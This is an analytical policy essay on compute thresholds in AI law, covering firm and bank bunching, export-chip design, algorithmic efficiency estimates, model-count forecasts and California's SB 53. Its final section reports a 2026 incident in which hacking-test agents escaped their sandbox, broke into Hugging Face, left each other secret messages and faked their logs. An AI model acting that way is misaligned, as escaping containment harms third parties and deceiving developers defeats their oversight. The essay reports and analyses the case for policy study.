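The French evidence is strong, but the French incentive to stay under the threshold is stronger than California's in one important way. Most of the French cost rises with every worker a firm employs, so it keeps growing far above the threshold, whereas the paperwork under SB 53 barely changes between a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and one trained with 2×10^27.

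American banks are a closer comparison. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed stress tests and other duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and stricter ones on banks with more than $50 billion. In *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, Hou and Warusawitharana (2018) counted the banks within 20 per cent of each threshold in the three years to early 2006 and again from 2015 to 2017.

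| Assets | Banks just below for each bank just above, 2003–2006 | The same ratio, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (threshold) | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $25 billion (no threshold) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| $50 billion (threshold) | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The unchanged ratio at $25 billion makes it unlikely that a general shift in bank sizes produced the pattern. The result at $50 billion is less certain because, on average, only about five banks were within the range in the later period. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds also expanded their assets and loans more slowly, which suggests they were deliberately limiting their growth. But Hou and Warusawitharana cite a study that found that banks subject to a cap on debit card fees recovered the lost revenue through other charges and did not avoid the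 $10 billion threshold.

In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) inferred the cost of regulation from how banks bunched below the thresholds. In their model, banks just above a threshold shrink to avoid the regulation and banks far above accept it, which is the same logic as in the table of training runs. They estimated that the duties cost a $50 billion bank about $4.2 million a year, or about 0.5 per cent of its profits. That was substantial, but much less than banks had reported in surveys. They found no costs when they applied the same method to round numbers without legal significance, or to the Dodd–Frank thresholds before the act.

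SB 53 could affect the size of training runs even if complying with it costs developers little. Banks earning about $800 million apparently changed their behaviour over a few million dollars a year, because a bank can stay slightly smaller at little cost.

Banks' response to a change in the thresholds is even more convincing evidence. In 2019 regulators dropped the $50 billion threshold for large-bank rules and introduced higher ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), which used data from 2016 to 2023, the bunching below $50 billion faded. Banks began to bunch below $100 billion, where they had previously been spread fairly evenly, and below $250 billion. The effect was stronger at $100 billion, where banks faced entirely new duties, than at $250 billion, where regulators mostly tightened existing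 ones.

Even so, five banks grew past $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it. Inflation and pandemic deposits probably pushed some of them over, so these numbers are weak evidence of the rules' effect. But they show that a threshold can cause bunching without stopping growth.

Banks also grow slowly enough to see the threshold coming and adjust. A bank growing 5 per cent a year takes more than four years to get from $8 billion in assets to $10 billion. A developer whose largest runs grow fourfold a year makes the same 25 per cent increase in about two months. It doesn't train a new flagship model that often, so it will often jump from well below the threshold to well above it without planning a run in between. I therefore expect much less bunching among frontier developers than among banks, even if the duties cost both the same.

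### Chips built to fit the export rules

Nvidia's AI chips for China are the clearest case of a company designing a product around a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an alternative to its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". A later chip for China, the H800, also stayed below the limit.

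Nvidia had a very strong incentive to avoid the restrictions, which had put about $400 million in quarterly sales to China at risk (Fortune, 2023). A developer that crosses California's threshold can still sell its model everywhere, so the chip case is much better evidence of what companies do to keep a market than of what they do to avoid paperwork.

A product may need to change very little to fall under a threshold. For the A800, Nvidia reduced the speed of the connections between chips, which was one of the things the US export rule measured. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, concluded that such chips could still offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The A800 had been on sale for about a year when BIS stopped using connection speed as a test in October 2023. BIS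 looked instead at a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres.

Training compute has the same problem, because a developer can sometimes reduce the compute that a law counts without reducing the model's capabilities nearly as much.

### Looking for bunching among AI models

Many developers have crossed the thresholds despite knowing about them. Kumar and Manning estimated that by April 2025, sixteen months after negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold, about 30 models exceeded 10^25 and about two exceeded 10^26. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with almost four times as much compute as the EU threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

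These counts show that thresholds don't stop developers from building larger models, but some developers may still have stayed just below a threshold while others crossed it. To test for this bunching, a researcher would have to compare the number of models just below each threshold with the number just above, as economists did for banks.

The available estimates of training compute are too imprecise to show whether developers keep runs just under the threshold. Even an estimate accurate to within a factor of two, which would be good for a model whose developer publishes no figure, could place a model trained with 9.5×10^25 operations anywhere from about 4.8×10^25 to 1.9×10^26. Yet the example above suggests that a duty as cheap as SB 53's would mainly affect runs between 10^26 and about 1.2×10^26. Errors of this size would hide any cluster of runs just below the threshold and any gap just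 above it.

Garicano and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. Their theory predicted a spike in the number of firms with exactly 49 workers, but errors in the employment data helped spread it into a broader bulge. They could still see the bulge because their data covered a whole country's firms and the errors were only a few workers.

AI researchers have very few models to study. Suppose four models were within 20 per cent of 10^26, and each was equally likely to be above or below it. At least three would be below the threshold by chance 31 per cent of the time, so even perfect measurements of four models would not settle whether developers deliberately stay under it.

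The way researchers collect the data could also hide bunching at 10^25. Epoch AI searched for models above that threshold by looking at recent releases from leading developers, top scores on benchmarks and the most downloaded large models. Such a search is likely to miss more models just below the threshold than above it, which would make any bunching look smaller than it was.

European regulators are better placed than outside researchers to tell whether developers keep training runs just under the threshold. Providers of general-purpose models, which the EU generally treats as those trained with at least 10^23 operations, must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources they used, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it. Some open-source models below 10^25 are exempt, but the office could still compare developers' own figures for models above and below that level.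 California has no similar source of data on models below its threshold.

A statement like Nvidia's about the A800 would settle the question for an individual model. Cohere warned that compute thresholds could encourage developers to "game" them instead of reducing risks, but it did not describe any run, its own or another developer's, that had been planned that way. A developer that did shrink a run to stay under a threshold would have little to gain by announcing it, so the lack of such announcements is weak evidence either way.

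A model that falls below the threshold is also not evidence that its developer was avoiding the law. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations. A developer could stay below that level without thinking about the law. It may have run out of money or chips, or wanted a smaller model that would be cheaper to run for millions of users. It may also have needed less compute to reach a given capability because its methods had improved. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that training models to reason often improves them more per operation than other kinds of post-training do.

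Evidence of avoidance would have to look more like the evidence from banks. After a law was passed, there would be an excess of training runs just under the threshold and a matching shortage just above it, with no similar pattern at a round number that none of these laws uses, such as 10^24. The comparison with other round numbers matters because engineers may simply like to plan runs of 10^26 operations.

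### How the counting rules narrow the incentive

A threshold is easier to avoid if a developer can stop counting training compute early. SB 53 prevents the simplest version of this by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) take a similar approach.

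Under the European guidelines, anything a provider does to its own model after the first stage of training is part of that model's life cycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The provider therefore can't restart the count by renaming an updated model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. The total excludes failed experiments and tests of the finished model. SB 53 leaves open two questions that the European guidelines settle.

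The guidelines accept estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. If a provider reports 9×10^24 operations, the true total could be as high as 1.29×10^25, well over the European threshold. That margin is as wide as the range in which shrinking a run is likely to be worthwhile. A provider close to the threshold might find it easier to choose favourable assumptions than to train a smaller model, although it has to document them.

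Europe also allows exceptions on both sides of its threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer that stops at 9×10^24 operations with an exceptionally good model therefore can't count on avoiding the extra duties. If a provider above the threshold rebuts the presumption of systemic risk, its extra duties end. Both rules reduce the incentive to stay just under the threshold, but only if the Commission is willing to use its discretion.

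Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. According to Freshfields, if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

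Suppose a company further trains a model that was originally trained with 3×10^25 operations. If it adds 9×10^24 operations, it stays below the one-third mark and normally has no duties as a provider, even though the finished model took 3.9×10^25 operations in total. If it adds 1.1×10^25, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties. A company that passes the mark with an ordinary general-purpose model only has to meet duties about its own changes and the data it added.

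This rule is generous to small companies, which SB 53 might treat as frontier developers after a little fine-tuning. But it creates another threshold for companies to stay under, which is higher for larger original models. For now, it probably affects very few companies. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that few current modifications are likely to use enough compute. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the act, but they aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

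## How efficiency gains carry capable models below a fixed threshold

A developer's models can fall below a compute threshold without the developer trying to avoid it. Training methods and data improve every year, so a capability that once took 10^26 operations later takes fewer, while the threshold in the law stays the same. Published estimates of these efficiency gains range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because the researchers measured different things.

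### What the estimates measure

Suppose one company needs 8×10^25 operations to train a model to a certain test score, and a year later another company reaches the same score with 2×10^25. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given capability takes, has improved fourfold. Despite its name, it includes anything that reduces the compute needed, such as better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the researchers behind the threefold estimate, argues that data may account for much of the improvement.

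A developer can also use the gain to build a better model with the same compute. If its methods are four times as efficient as those of 2023, a run of 5×10^25 operations produces roughly the model that would have taken 2×10^26 operations in 2023. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute. The legal thresholds apply to actual operations, so this run would be at half the American threshold, although a 2023 model with the same abilities would have been at twice that threshold.

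Researchers estimate the yearly efficiency gain in two main ways. One is to pick a level of capability and track how fast the smallest amount of compute anyone has used to reach it falls. This is simple, but each trend usually rests on a handful of models. The other is to take data from many models and fit an equation linking compute, date and capability, but the estimate then depends on whether the equation is right. Both methods need training-compute figures, which developers seldom publish.

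### Threefold and sixfold

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, all measuring how well models predicted two standard bodies of text, and fitted an equation based on scaling laws. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

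This estimate is now historical, because its data end before developers began training models to reason at length. The data also cover only the first stage of training. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. If the companies with the best methods also tend to train the largest models, or the smallest, the estimate could be far off in either direction. Epoch AI concedes in its review that this objection, from the researcher Parker Whitfill, is potentially devastating.

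The newer estimate uses practical tests. Most tests become too easy for the best models within a year or two, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. The researchers related capability to compute like this:

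capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. If b rises over a year, developers can reach the same capability with less compute:

yearly gain = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in size but used the same methods. They had enough data for only three such families, all made by Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by k gives 1.77, which means efficiency rose about sixfold (e^1.77) a year.

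The estimate depends heavily on those twelve models. It is fivefold using the first Llama family alone, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is a factor of 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They also estimated about ninefold when they tracked the models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable models.

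### Catching up with an existing model

The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a quick analysis that Scher warned might contain major mistakes. Scher asked how fast the compute needed to match a model falls once somebody has built it. The data were models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each five-point step on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had each set a new low for the compute used to reach it.

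The median line fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave 57-fold, which the title rounds up. That average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, which fell about 30,000-fold a year. Without that line, the same weights give about 25-fold.

That line begins with Grok 3, released in February 2025. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored above 45. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6×10^26 operations for Grok 3 and about 3.4×10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a tenth as much. Anthropic needed much less compute than xAI; as Scher acknowledges, training methods did not improve tenfold in a week. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 3 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two were about equally capable on this index.

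Rohin Shah, who co-authored the sixfold estimate, objected in the comments that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both models and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly train for the tests and the questions leak into training data. But their predictions of how much compute a score of 65 would take by September 2026 were similar. Shah expected a fall of about 13-fold in a year, and Scher expected about 20-fold. Scher's overall estimate is also 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

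Matching an existing model is easier than being first, because developers know it can be done, often know roughly how, and can train a small model on a large one's output. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. The sixfold estimate leaves out models known to have been trained on a larger model's output, while Scher's includes them.

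Scher's choice is better for a legal threshold, because legislators want to know how soon somebody could build an equally dangerous model below the number, and learning from a larger model doesn't make a model safer. Counting the operations that produced the training text, as the European guidelines do, would change little, because a model with 10^11 active parameters needs about 2×10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, which is 2 per cent of the European threshold.

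Some of the compute saved in training is used later, when people run the model. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and used about a tenth as much training compute, but it wrote so much more for each answer that it cost more to run.

Falling prices are a poor guide to training efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites annual falls of 9- to 900-fold in the price of using a model of fixed capability. Those falls also reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and developers' willingness to spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A developer that does this cuts its prices while using more training compute.

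Epoch AI's review gives a best guess for efficiency gains of about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The evidence doesn't justify much more precision. A rate as low as threefold looks unlikely for catching up in recent years, and even Shah agreed that it was too low.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the inventions behind the historical efficiency gains. The researchers trained small language models, swapped modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The modern components included the transformer, which nearly all language models now use in place of an older design called the LSTM. Together, the components improved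 efficiency 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold efficiency gain in small models, even when they included other researchers' estimates for better data and similar improvements. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

When researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew as the target got harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3×10^22 operations, roughly the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, the researchers estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and a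 better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

The extrapolation is long, since none of the models tested had more than 30 million parameters, and the experiments didn't cover better data, reasoning or anything invented after 2023. Still, the result changes how to interpret a yearly rate of efficiency gains. If a new design helps large models most, measured efficiency keeps rising as companies train larger models, even if nobody invents anything else.

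Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a technique that doubles the transformer's efficiency once, at every size. As models using this technique grow larger, their efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but after the first doubling it doesn't improve at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

A regulator cares about the second kind of comparison. If a company reaches a dangerous capability next year, it will be using next year's methods, and the compute needed to match it will fall only if someone improves on those methods. Long historical trends may therefore overstate how fast models fall below a threshold. Scher's approach avoids this problem because it starts from recent models that companies actually trained.

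### From a yearly rate to a date

If a capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

C ÷ g^t

If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln g years. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
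|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.8×10^25 | 2.3×10^25 | 37 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 study | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0×10^25 | 1.0×10^24 | 12 months |
| 60× | Scher's higher figure | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 7 months |

If a capability takes exactly 10^26 operations to reach, any improvement in methods brings it below a 10^26 threshold. How long a threshold works therefore depends on how far below the point of danger it is set, and Heim and Koessler recommend leaving such a safety margin.

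Suppose that when President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, training a model with some dangerous capability would have taken 10^27 operations with existing methods, ten times the order's threshold. If efficiency had then improved threefold a year, developers could have reached the capability with 10^26 operations by December 2025, a month before California's SB 53 took effect. At sixfold a year, they could have done so by February 2025, and at sixtyfold, by May 2024.

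The formula gives the least compute that a developer with the best methods would need. Other developers would need more, and a company that could manage with less might still choose a bigger training run to get a better model.

The formula is also less reliable at lower amounts of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that sustained 10^14 operations per second for a year would perform about 3×10^21. According to the formula, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only that many in about nine years if efficiency improved threefold a year, six years at sixfold and two and a half at sixtyfold. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the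 largest gains depend on scale, progress would slow well before then. At 10^16 operations, they think the whole gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold.

### Bigger budgets push more models over

Meanwhile, companies have been spending more on training, which pushes models up toward the threshold. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate.

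Epoch AI lists 33 models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, up from about 30 in April 2025, and another 22 that might have. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number by December 2026 is almost certainly higher. Only two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It puts GPT-4.5, often assumed to be above 10^26, at 6.4×10^25.

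When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Efficiency gains make the method harder to use, because the estimate is too high when a company has unusually good methods. Epoch AI limits this problem by using only fairly efficient models for comparison. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because methods had improved since the comparison models came out.

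Kumar and Manning's 2028 forecast totals come from a year-by-year projection. The table gives their medians for the end of each year, with 90 per cent intervals.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

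The forecast assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training released models, and that this share would be divided between large and small models in the same proportions as in the past. When the method was applied to 2020 through 2023, its intervals contained the actual model count for every year. This is limited evidence that the method works, because it was fitted to data from those years and some of the intervals were very wide.

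Epoch AI used a different method in May 2025 and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or 10 if investment was weak and 80 if it boomed. It concluded that a regulator would have to either handle many covered models or raise the threshold over time.

These forecasts may be too high for the 10^26 threshold because they assume that companies will keep turning bigger budgets into bigger training runs. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26. If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest run by then would have taken about 3×10^27. Some companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but they have also found ways to improve their models without larger runs.

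### Covering weak models and missing strong ones

GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 operations to train, twice the European threshold, and scores 21.5 on the index Scher used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which a Chinese company released in September 2025, took about 3.8×10^24 and scores 65.9. A rule based only on the European threshold would therefore cover GPT-4 but miss DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, even though the DeepSeek model is clearly more capable. The index somewhat exaggerates the gap between them because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023, and because the DeepSeek model does much of its computation when it answers.

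Because companies differ in efficiency, a fixed threshold can cover one model and miss an equally capable one of the same age. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own techniques changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. At that extreme, one company would need 10^26 operations to match a model that another could train with 1.6×10^24.

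It is less clear whether a fixed threshold will come to cover too many models than whether it will miss some. Kumar and Manning expect about three models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, so a run of 10^26 would be less than a hundredth the size of the largest. Such a model would be ordinary by 2028 standards, but its developer would presumably train it with 2028 methods, so it would probably be far more capable than anything that existed in 2023.

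Heim and Koessler looked above the frontier in order to cover models whose abilities nobody has yet seen. A law with that purpose would gain little from covering a model when dozens like it already exist, because regulators could examine those and would have good evidence about what they can do. If the law is instead meant to stop any model from helping an amateur make a bioweapon, it should cover that model, and it fails by missing equally dangerous models below the threshold. Critics such as Hooker object that a fixed number goes out of date. They are right in both cases, but the number would have to rise for the first purpose and fall for the second.

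### Whether the leaders stay above the number

Defenders of fixed thresholds can reply, as Heim and Koessler did about improvements made after training, that better methods help large models too. A company with more efficient methods can train a smaller model that matches last year's best or a larger one that beats it, and competition favours the larger one. If the most capable models keep using the most compute, a fixed threshold still covers the models in which each new danger first appears.

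The evidence for this is fairly good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold in its data, while improvements shared across the industry made models only 7.5 times as efficient. It describes companies' private techniques mostly as a way to fit existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. Gundlach and colleagues also offer support, as they say the companies with the most compute gain the most from new methods.

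Even when the ranking is right, a fixed threshold covers the leading company only if its training run exceeds the number. A company with a large enough lead in efficiency can build the best model in the world with less compute than that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the best models of August 2025, took about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed about as well. A fifth of Grok 4's 5×10^26 operations is 10^26, so as far as outsiders can tell, GPT-5 was right at the American threshold.

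Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations weakens the defence more directly, because some of those models advanced the frontier. It doesn't refute the defence entirely. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, and a company needs only one model above the line to take on SB 53's company-wide duties. The defence is therefore stronger for a law that covers the whole company after one large run than for one that applies to each model separately. It is weakest for a new company that has excellent methods but has never trained a very large model.

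A fixed threshold also works only if covering the leading models is enough. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best model with publicly downloadable weights in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking and related tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. That comparison measures time, not compute, so it doesn't show whether the followers were below any threshold. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower could match a model trained with 2×10^26 operations six months later using about 8×10^25.

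If the leading developer's tests reveal a new danger, a regulator may have about half a year before others can reproduce it. Some of them could do so with models that the law doesn't cover and that nobody can recall once people have downloaded the weights. Half a year is enough time to warn hospitals and software companies or to fix known security flaws, but California took nearly two years to get from its first frontier safety bill to duties in force.

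## California in 2026: an incident, a disclosure and a dispute over the number

The first hard case under SB 53 came in July 2026, just over six months after the law took effect. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when run as agents, which work through long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the closed network meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident.

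The law's definition of a reportable incident would probably have excluded the intrusion at any threshold. The case is therefore poor evidence against the threshold of 10^26 operations, which some people have since blamed. Anthropic's disclosure about its own models that December is much better evidence against it.

### The intrusion and the state's answer

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models involved in the incident included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems, to see their full ability. It had asked them to hack, but not to leave the test network or attack anybody else. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and ended it without help, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. Nobody has reported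 an injury.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, one of its deputy directors, Jonathan Snow, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents.

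Snow was talking about reporting when using the word "threshold", and neither of the office's statements mentions compute. The word is easy to misread because SB 53 has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million, as well as a minimum severity for the incidents that developers must report.

### Which condition the incident failed

There are three possible explanations. OpenAI might have trained the models with too little compute for the law to cover them, the incident might have come too early in their development, or it might not have been the kind of incident that developers have to report.

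*California SB 53* (2025) requires any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. It lists four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results | The agents broke into another company's servers; no known injury | No |
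| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale | No |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control; no known injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour | The agents faked some of their activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

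SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. In July the agents did both, but they didn't cause enough harm to meet the definition.

Deception is the only category that doesn't depend on actual harm, so it is the best basis for arguing that OpenAI should have reported. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed this one to make models hack. KQED's article therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs. By hiding an attack on another company from their developer, the agents arguably showed a materially higher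 risk of catastrophe. METR's report came out in late August, so Snow may not have known about the logs when he spoke.

The models' stage of development seems to have mattered less than some coverage suggests, because none of the four categories is limited to released models. OpenAI was running a test, but that matters only to the deception category, and perhaps not even there.

The compute condition may not have been met either. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either named model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, an earlier model, took almost exactly 10^26 operations, so its successors could be above or below the threshold. But OpenAI has published a framework for complying with SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself a frontier developer. State officials could also have ended the argument by saying that the models were too small, if they had thought so.

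According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, one amendment narrowed the definition by limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept developers' assessments of risks from internal use out of public view. The law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could in principle have told the state itself, but the same definition would have applied.

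The reporting duty was therefore dormant for a reason unrelated to compute. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. According to Mission Local, she was referring to the level of threat. A company could train a model with five times the compute needed to fall under the law and still have nothing to report until someone is hurt.

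Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, appears to disagree. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports him as saying that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The article paraphrases a statement he made in English and presents the claim as his own, though he may have been passing on somebody else's finding. The claim is partly right if OpenAI trained the models with less than 10^26 operations, because the incident then met neither the compute requirement nor the harm requirement. Even so, a lower threshold would have made it reportable only if officials accepted the argument about deception.

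### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. They would also have to improve their security throughout development.

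This request addresses the part of the law that failed. The proposed wording doesn't require an injury or even a completed break-in, so it would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face if the models counted as frontier models.

The amendment would leave the compute threshold unchanged, however, which creates a problem for unfinished models. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.5×10^26 operations and tests the model's hacking ability halfway through. SB 53 treats the company as a frontier developer from the first day of the run, but the half-trained model has used only 7.5×10^25 operations and may not yet be a frontier model. If it broke out during the test, the amended law might not apply. To cover this case, the amendment would also have to count the compute a developer plans to use.

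OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company saying its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had already paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, until it could put stronger security in place. A company that has paid for such controls loses little if the law requires them. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might struggle with the expense.

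That suspicion is fair, but as long as the compute threshold stays at 10^26, the new duties would apply only to developers that can afford a training run costing something like $100 million. They might hurt OpenAI's closest rivals, but they would hardly affect a startup.

### Whether the vetoed bill would have covered it

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED after the hack that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work wasn't finished. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

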